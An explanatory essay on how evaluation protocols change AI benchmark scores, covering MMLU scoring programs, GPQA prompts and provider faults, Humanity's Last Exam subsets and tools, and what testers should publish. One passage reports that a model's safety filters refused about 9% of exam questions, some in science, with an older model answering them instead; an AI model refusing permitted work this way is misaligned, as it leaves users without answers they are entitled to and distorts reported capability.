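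Failed calls can also raise or lower a score. Suppose model A would get its usual 70 answers right on the 100-question test, but ten requests fail. Five of those are on questions it would have answered correctly. It scores 65% if failures count as wrong and 72% if the tester leaves them out. Only a tester who retries the ten requests gets 70%. Leaving them out inflates the score here because the failures fell disproportionately on questions that were hard for the model. This is plausible in practice because hard questions lead to long responses, which are more likely to run out of time or space.

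Artificial Analysis says that its scores on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, aren't directly comparable with those from the company Surge AI because the two run the test differently. Both use the same 100 tasks, but Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself, while Surge sends the original file to the model's provider. They also use different language models as graders.

### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

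In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public model ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, noticed that Meta's LLaMA language models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained that the leaderboard and the LLaMA team had used different programs to run the test. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs: the original one by MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's Harness, which the leaderboard used.

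All three programs used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one, but their prompts differed slightly. The original and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

The larger difference was in how each program decided what the model had answered:

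- The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest, the method Hendrycks and colleagues had used for GPT-3.
- HELM took the model's most probable next word out of its whole vocabulary. If that wasn't the correct letter, the answer was wrong.
- The Harness calculated the probability of each complete option, the letter followed by its text, and took the highest. To do this it combined the probabilities of all the words in the option. A tester could also adjust for length, because every extra word makes a complete option less probable.

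Suppose the correct answer is A. The model gives A a probability of 20% as the next word, C 15%, B and D almost nothing, and "The" 30%. The original program compares only the four letters, so it records A and marks the answer correct. HELM records "The" and marks it incorrect. The Harness compares the complete options, each made up of a letter and its text. If the text of option A has a probability of 1% after its letter and the text of option C has 4%, the complete options have probabilities of 0.2% and 0.6%, so the Harness records C and marks the answer incorrect.

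| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Scores from the original program and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points. The five solved examples probably led most models to answer with a letter, so it rarely mattered that HELM considered other words too.

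Falcon 40B ranked first under the Harness, ahead of LLaMA 65B, but third under the other two programs. No fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other, because LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under the Harness, LLaMA 7B scored about the same, and Falcon 7B scored almost 10 points higher. Three of the models scored close to the 25% chance level when they had to pick a letter, but 33% to 35% under the Harness. They may have assigned a higher probability to the wording of the right answer without being able to connect it to its letter.

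Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and compared its Harness score with the published figure would have concluded that the training had gone wrong. The Harness's developers later changed their program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all its models.

### Four ways to run GPQA Diamond

This problem is less common now, because testers mostly let a model write out its reasoning and then extract the letter of its answer. But they still use different prompts. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared how four widely used software libraries run GPQA Diamond.

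| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Form of the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | yes | not specified | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | no | one of the four letters | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | no | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at its high reasoning setting. The average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points is about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeating the test with a single implementation produced about as much variation.

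This is good evidence that the prompt no longer makes a large difference for a reasoning model on a simple multiple-choice test. It could still make a small difference, because 198 questions are too few to detect an effect of two or three points. If testers using different prompts report 76% for one model and 79% for another, a reader still can't tell which model is better.

#### Faults at the provider

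The choice of provider had a larger effect. Anyone can run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score depended on the provider, and Epoch AI found several kinds of fault:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived.
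- Some returned empty responses, or cut them off before they reached the limit on length.
- Some had a lower limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and several providers didn't allow that many.
- Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to providers. The model therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

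Provider bugs affected newer models more than established ones. GLM-4.6, a recent release at the time, scored noticeably worse at some providers, while the older Qwen3 was more consistent. Providers usually fix these bugs over time, but independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out.

Nearly all of these faults lower a score. So if an independent tester gets a much lower result than the developer for a new open model, a fault at the provider is a likely explanation, and a score measured a few weeks later may be better evidence.

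The size of the loss also depends on how the tester treats errors. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, because it wanted to measure the providers. For its public results, it normally repeats requests until no errors remain. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, reviews any request that still fails, and doesn't publish a result if persistent failures have affected it.

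#### Tests with more moving parts

Protocol affects scores more when a model works through a task in many steps. Such tasks require a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most testers use.

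Technical problems can also change the set of questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be between 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved. A model with that score would rank above one that scored 50% on all 500, but might not rank above one that scored 69%.

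### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Developers have a reason to choose a flattering protocol, such as unreported majority voting. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond score for that model with the published one. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gaps were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose developer reported a score 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and Mistral Large, whose published score was 2.7 points lower. The published Mistral score came from an outside tester, but the company had endorsed it.

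The published score was higher for six of the eight models, and the average gap was 0.7 points. Any inflation by developers was therefore small.

However, the test was lenient. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points include noise from the choice of questions, which should largely cancel out when both scores come from the same 198 questions. A published score had to be about four to six points away from Epoch AI's before it counted as different. The analysis also covers only one fairly simple benchmark and one model per developer. It doesn't include the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch AI's.

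### Five scores on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is a harder case because the name now refers to several sets of questions. The first two scores in the next table are from Phan and colleagues' early 2025 results. The next two are from Artificial Analysis, one from its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* and the other from October 2026. The last is the launch score of Anthropic's newest model, from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

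| Score | Model | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | o1 | full HLE | no |
| 13.4% | o3-mini | HLE without image questions | no |
| 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 2,158 text-only HLE questions | no |
| 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions | no |
| 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE | yes |

#### Scores on a subset

In the early 2025 table, the best score on the full benchmark was 8.0%. o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the text questions, because it couldn't read images. Readers can still compare the two scores with some arithmetic.

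Suppose a model scores A on a subset that makes up a share s of the full test. Its score on the full test would be between sA, if it got every other question wrong, and sA + (1 − s), if it got them all right. o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions, which are about 86% of HLE, so it would have scored at least 0.86 × 13.4% = 11.5% on the full benchmark, more than o1's 8.0%. Even if all of o1's correct answers were on text questions, it would have got only 8.0%/0.86 = 9.3% of those right, less than o3-mini's 13.4%. Phan and colleagues tested both models, so the data supports the conclusion that o3-mini did better on HLE.

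The same method works for comparing o1's 8.0% with Claude Fable 5's 55.5%. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to between 48% and 62% on all 2,500 questions. Even the low end of that range is 40 points above o1's score, a much larger gap than a different grader or prompt is likely to produce. Models clearly improved a great deal on HLE between early 2025 and 2026.

The exact size of the improvement is less certain. In April 2025, Phan and colleagues replaced a preview version of the benchmark with the final one, removing faulty questions and ones that were easy to look up, though they found that models' scores stayed similar. They also note that graders can disagree on borderline answers, for example over how precise a number has to be. The questions are public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. The organisers hold back a private set to check for this, but published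 no scores on it with the final version.

#### One score from two models

Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% includes answers from another model. Fable 5 has safety filters that block some requests about biology, chemistry and computer security. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in June with an option that passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's whole set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions.

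Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on HLE, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Its score at the time was 53%, which included Opus 4.8's answers to the questions it refused. If refusals had counted as wrong answers, its score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of those questions Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in tests that used this fallback, but much lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

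Both treatments are defensible. Someone who uses Fable 5 with the fallback turned on gets answers from both, so the combined score describes the accuracy that person would see. But it's the wrong score for judging Fable 5's accuracy on its own.

Even under a shared protocol, scores may not show which model is better. Claude Opus 5 is second on the same leaderboard with 54.9%, 0.6 points behind the first-place model. That gap is about 13 questions out of 2,158, well within the margin of error of about two points.

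#### HLE-Diamond is a different test

Claude Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond and Fable 5's 55.5% on the original HLE don't show which model is better at answering HLE questions. Artificial Analysis ran both tests without tools, but it says that scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. HLE-Diamond is a smaller set of cleaned-up questions, and corrections alone raised scores by around ten points in the HLE-Verified audit. Some questions have changed, but even if none had, HLE-Diamond contains at most 40% of the original questions, so a model's score on it would leave a range of at least 60 points for its score on the full set.

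Images can also distort comparisons within HLE-Diamond, because models that can't read them still have to answer the 272 image questions from the text alone. Suppose two models each get 70% of the text questions right. One can see the images and gets 70% of those questions right as well, so it scores 70%. The other gets 10% of them right from the text alone, and its score is

0.728 × 70% + 0.272 × 10% = 53.7%

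The 16-point gap matters to someone who needs a model that can read diagrams, but the models are equally good for someone who will only send text. Artificial Analysis left the image questions out of its older version of HLE to make models easier to compare.

#### With and without tools

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools. The effect of tools is clearest when the same model is tested with and without them. On the exam by Phan and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code execution, with a limit of 3 million tokens.

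Web search also makes scores harder to compare, because HLE's questions and answers are on the internet. In the Mythos Preview test, the search tool blocked websites known to discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 then read all the transcripts and flagged any in which the model seemed to have found an answer on such a site. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. A tester who blocked fewer sites might get a higher score from the same model.

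Subtracting the eight points that Mythos Preview gained from tools isn't a reliable way to estimate Fable 5.2's score without them (it would give about 66%), because tools may help the two models by different amounts. A model that already knows more has fewer questions left on which search could help, and another might be better at using the tools. Fable 5.2 is probably stronger than Fable 5, which scored 55.5% without tools, but these two scores alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

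Fable 5.2's 74.2% and Opus 5.5's 68% are even harder to compare, because the questions, tools and testers all differ. These two scores are no basis for ranking Fable 5.2 six points ahead of Opus 5.5, even if Fable 5.2 is the better model.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

These problems would disappear if every tester used the same protocol, but identical settings can still be unfair. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by four points when both were tested under the Harness, and lost by eight when both were tested under the original program. Similarly, a limit of 32,000 tokens for every model would harm only the models that need more.

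The alternative is to find the best settings for each model. The scores are then closer to what a skilled user would get, and for some purposes this approach is clearly right. Someone testing whether any model can carry out a dangerous task shouldn't rely on a prompt that suits only some of them. OpenAI says that if a poor setup prevents a model from showing an ability, the score doesn't measure that ability.

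Testers rarely put equal effort into every model. A developer knows its own model's best prompt and may test a rival's model with default settings. Picking the best of several results also inflates a score through luck. If four prompts are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

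In practice, careful testers compromise between using identical settings and tailoring them to each model. Artificial Analysis tests all models under what it calls identical conditions, but it uses a developer's recommended temperature if there is one and lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. It applies these rules to every model, but the resulting temperatures and output limits can differ. OpenAI similarly suggests that a controlled comparison can use a small set of standard scaffolds, as long as the tester chooses them beforehand.

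For ranking models, this middle course seems better than either extreme. It removes settings that would severely handicap a particular model without letting anyone tune until their preferred model wins. OpenAI's example of a shared scaffold for coding tests is its own product, Codex CLI. The code is open, but OpenAI developed it alongside its own models, so it may suit them better than others. A neutral scaffold, or a set of several, would be safer.

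### What to do with two published scores

OpenAI's guidance distinguishes a controlled comparison, in which both models have the same tasks, scoring and budget, from a test of the most a system can do. Two scores from different publications are seldom a controlled comparison. A reader can work out which conclusions the scores support in six steps, assuming that any unpublished setting differs between the two tests.

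1. Look for a tester who ran both models under one protocol. If there is one, use those scores and go to step 6. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, changed its tasks and software, it ran models again under the new setup rather than mixing old and new results.
2. Decide whether the question is about the models or about complete systems, including tools and any fallback model.
3. Check the version and number of questions. If one score covers a subset of the other's questions, calculate the range of possible scores on the full set. If the questions themselves changed, compare the scores only if the tester has measured the effect of the change.
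4. Check how the answers became a score, including the grader, the number of attempts, any voting, and what happened to refusals and failed calls.
5. Check the tools, scaffold and reasoning budget. If they differ, the scores compare two systems, and the gap can't be credited to the models alone.
6. Compare the gap with the margin of error and with the likely effect of any setting that still differs. If the gap is clearly larger than both together, it shows which score would be higher under a shared protocol, but not by how much.

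The comparison of FrontierCode scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon stops at step 5 because the models ran at different effort settings. Fable at Xhigh scored eight points higher than Carbon at Medium, which is useful to a developer who would run them at those settings, but the scores don't show which model is better at the same effort or cost. FrontierCode also has only 132 tasks, so the margin of error on a single score near 50% could be as wide as 8.5 points.

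## When one number is enough and what to publish beside it

Checking two protocols line by line takes time, and a single percentage is often enough for the many readers who only want to know roughly how good a model is. It is easy to calculate, and anyone who has the marks can check it by adding them up. An ability estimate needs results from many other models and a choice of curve, so two careful analysts can get different values from the same answers. The estimate may also add little, because it often ranks models in nearly the same order as the percentage.

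A model's accuracy also doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, so adding a third model can't change the order of two others. HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, ranked models in 2023 by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across tests. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that HELM's top two models swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was included. A model gains wins by beating a weaker model from the same family on every test, even if only narrowly.

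### Ranking models with fewer questions

Testing one model on HELM could cost more than $10,000, so Perlitz and colleagues examined how much of the testing was necessary. They took the results of 37 models and repeatedly drew smaller samples of questions. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking was nearly the same as with all 65,000. With one question in 400, the models still fell into the same small groups.

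The exact ranking was less reliable. Neighbouring models often swapped places even when the samples were as large as the full benchmark, and Perlitz and colleagues concluded that HELM couldn't reliably identify the best model. Leaving out whole datasets also reduced reliability much more than leaving out questions from each one. Their more efficient version of HELM therefore keeps every dataset and starts with a small sample of questions. It adds more only if the model may rank high enough for its exact place to matter, which cuts the computation by a factor of up to 200.

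In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar stability when they tested 18 recent models on coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The most informative 10% of the questions and prompts gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in each field. But they identified the most informative items using results from the same 18 models, which makes close agreement easier to reach.

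A ranking can stay nearly the same even when the scores change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a shortened, 40-task test that needs only 17% of the full test's runs. Switching to it changes the order of only about seven of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 entries. Scores differ from those on the full test by 2.3 points on average and 9.8 at most.

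*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains the difference with a simple equation. If y is a model's full score and x its score on the smaller set, then

x = αy + β + ε

where α stretches or shrinks the scale, β shifts every score by the same amount, and ε is what remains for each model. If α is positive and ε is small, the order stays the same whatever happens to the level. Dropping the 60 questions that didn't separate models A, B and G had exactly this effect. It moved A and B from 70% to 50% and G from 74% to 60%, which fits x = 2.5y − 125 with nothing left over.

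Estimating a model's full score from a small subset of questions takes more information. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) use question-level results from other models, typically 30 of them. They choose questions that are closely related to the full score but add little duplicate information, then fit an equation to predict that score. With 5% of the questions, this method gave smaller errors and better rankings than earlier methods, though it worked less well when results were available from very few other models. Because the equation is fitted to existing models, testers should check it again before relying on it for a much stronger one.

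### How far one score predicts another

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning or effort setting) that Artificial Analysis had tested on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single weighted combination of the 12 scores accounted for 79% of their variation.

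Researchers call such a shared dimension a general factor, after a similar pattern in human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds one, accounting for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Those scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. An older analysis of a different leaderboard put the figure at 65.6% (reviewed in Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Other researchers have found three or eight factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

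To test what a single number misses, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, the simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models but the separate scores are still worth publishing. Even with 77% explained, the typical prediction error was about half a standard deviation, which is enough to rank two similar models in the wrong order.

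Some of the correlation reflects progress over time. If old models are bad at everything and new ones are good at everything, scores on all benchmarks will rise together, even if models from the same month have quite different strengths. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so this is a hint at most.

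In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using the answers of more than 4,000 leaderboard models to individual questions. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A single percentage therefore mixes general ability with something specific to that benchmark, and the two can't be separated using the total alone.

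### What a breakdown by label can miss

The obvious remedy is to publish accuracy by subject or question type. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores between questions each of these labels explains. Their benchmark has 615 open-ended questions from 238 business school cases in 18 disciplines. They classified questions by whether they are numerical, whether they are subjective, and whether the case is about a real firm. A language model marked each answer against a checklist and gave partial credit. The researchers averaged three models' scores on each question and corrected their estimates for the number of categories in each label.

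| Label | Variation in question scores explained |
|---|---|
| Question type | 2.6% |
| Discipline | 3.6% |
| Question type and discipline | 5.1% |
| Source case | 22% |

The case a question came from explained far more of the variation than its type and discipline together, but nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. The rest was between cases, but not all of it counts towards the 22%, because with fewer than three questions per case, the case averages would differ a lot by chance. A table of scores by discipline and question type would leave about 95% of the variation unexplained. No label could explain all the variation, since some comes from chance in the models' answers and in the marking.

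A label can explain little of the variation and still matter to a user. For right-or-wrong marks and two groups of questions, the share explained is

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)² / (A(1 − A))

where w is the first group's share of the test, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies on the two groups, and A is the total. If a model scores 75% on one half of a test and 65% on the other, the label explains only 1.2% of the variation, yet few users would ignore a ten-point gap. For model A, with 90% on multiple choice and 40% on short answers, format explains 29%. For model B it explains nothing.

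Averaging scores under coarse labels can also hide a gap. Across the whole business benchmark, questions about real firms scored only 1.9 points higher than questions about fictional ones, but in finance they scored 15 points higher (85.9% against 70.9%). Patel and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on real companies' accounts. Separate tables by discipline and by type of firm would not have shown the finance gap.

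Breaking scores down by measured difficulty may be better than breaking them down by topic. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, sorted SQuAD's questions by estimated difficulty, divided them into ten test sets and scored 125 models on each. A model's F1 score typically varied by 12.5 points between the sets, compared with 1.8 when they sorted by length and 1.2 when they drew the sets at random. So the stability Perlitz and colleagues found under random sampling doesn't carry over to a test with easier or harder questions.

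### Where the total isn't enough

A single percentage is enough for a rough ranking, or for tracking one model family over several years on an unchanged test. It is a poor way to choose between models with similar scores. On the business benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%. When only fully complete answers counted, Fable 5 led 50.9% to 49.6%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so the choice should depend on price, speed or the questions a buyer cares about.

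The total can also mislead someone who will use a model for only one kind of question. A company that needs short factual answers should prefer model B to model A, even though their totals are equal. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from image recognition. A system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

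Claims about a specific skill also need more than a high score. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse", but it relied on backgrounds and source watermarks and hadn't learned to recognise ships or horses. A breakdown by category might still have shown high accuracy on both. Researchers can find such shortcuts only by looking at individual pictures and answers.

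### Publishing the marks

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break down results by features likely to affect performance and to explain how they combined the scores. They also want benchmark designers to vary those features systematically and label every question. Their most useful proposal is to publish each system's result on every question, along with information about the question, because readers can then break down the results in ways the original tester didn't think of. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

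Shared records make this easier. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common file format and a public database for test results, with records for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has sections for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with any error bars. An optional companion file holds the prompts, responses and marks for individual questions. Unknown settings are marked as missing instead of being filled in with defaults. The database also keeps conflicting results, so it can hold all of LLaMA 65B's very different MMLU scores, each with the program that produced it.

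Researchers at Stanford publish question-level results as response matrices, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Their matrix for the exam by Phan and colleagues has 19 models and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the cells contain a result. The averages published beside it may therefore cover different questions for different models, which makes them risky to compare. Two models have an average of exactly zero, which is more likely a fault in the data than a true score. Both problems would be harder to notice in a table of totals alone.

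A matrix of each model's marks on each question is enough for a paired comparison. Land and Bikel need only this matrix to search for wrong answer keys, so other people can audit a benchmark long after its release without paying to run the models again.

The main objection to publishing details is that future models may train on any questions and answers that testers put online, which can spoil the test. The Stanford matrix leaves out the text of the HLE questions for this reason, but it shows the reference answers and samples of the models' responses. Some of those responses repeat parts of the question, including a line of code from a statistics problem. For a private test, it is safer to publish only question numbers, labels and marks. Outsiders can still make paired comparisons and new breakdowns by label, but they can't judge whether a question was fair.

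Breaking a score down also produces small groups of questions. A model that gets seven out of ten questions right in a subject has a 95% interval of about ±28 points, so most apparent strengths and weaknesses in groups that small mean little. Comparing many subjects produces false alarms, just as comparing many models does, so Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important groups in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that labelling questions takes a lot of work and that privacy sometimes prevents publication.

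### A report for model A

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, the international measurement network whose guidance the first section introduced, asks testers to provide enough information for people to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. For a 100-question test, this information fits in a short table. Model A, its results and the settings below are invented, and the intervals and chance levels follow from the invented counts.

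| Item | Invented value for model A |
|---|---|
| Total accuracy | 70% (70 of 100), 95% interval 61% to 79% |
| Four-option questions | 90% (54 of 60), 95% interval 82% to 98% |
| Short-answer questions | 40% (16 of 40), 95% interval 25% to 55% |
| Chance level | 25% on four-option questions, about 0% on short answers, 15% overall |
| Wrong answers | 20 (6 four-option, 14 short-answer) |
| Abstentions | 10 (all short-answer) |
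| Runs | 1, with one attempt per question and no voting |
| Questions | Version 1.0, all 100 questions, no images |
| Answer key | A second person checked every answer |
| Prompt and tools | No solved examples, no tools |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.6, at most 32,000 tokens per response |
| Access | The developer's own API |
| Grader | Text pattern for letters, language model with the reference answer for short answers |
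| Failed calls | 3, all successful when repeated |
| Tester and date | Independent laboratory, 1 December 2026 |
| Question-level results | Public marks for each question number, with the question text and responses withheld |

The short-answer interval is wide but still informative. The invented model B scored 70% on the same 40 questions, with an interval of 56% to 84%, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck. The number of abstentions is also useful to a user who can tolerate blanks. Model A attempted 30 of the short-answer questions and got 16 right, so it is right about 53% of the time when it answers one.
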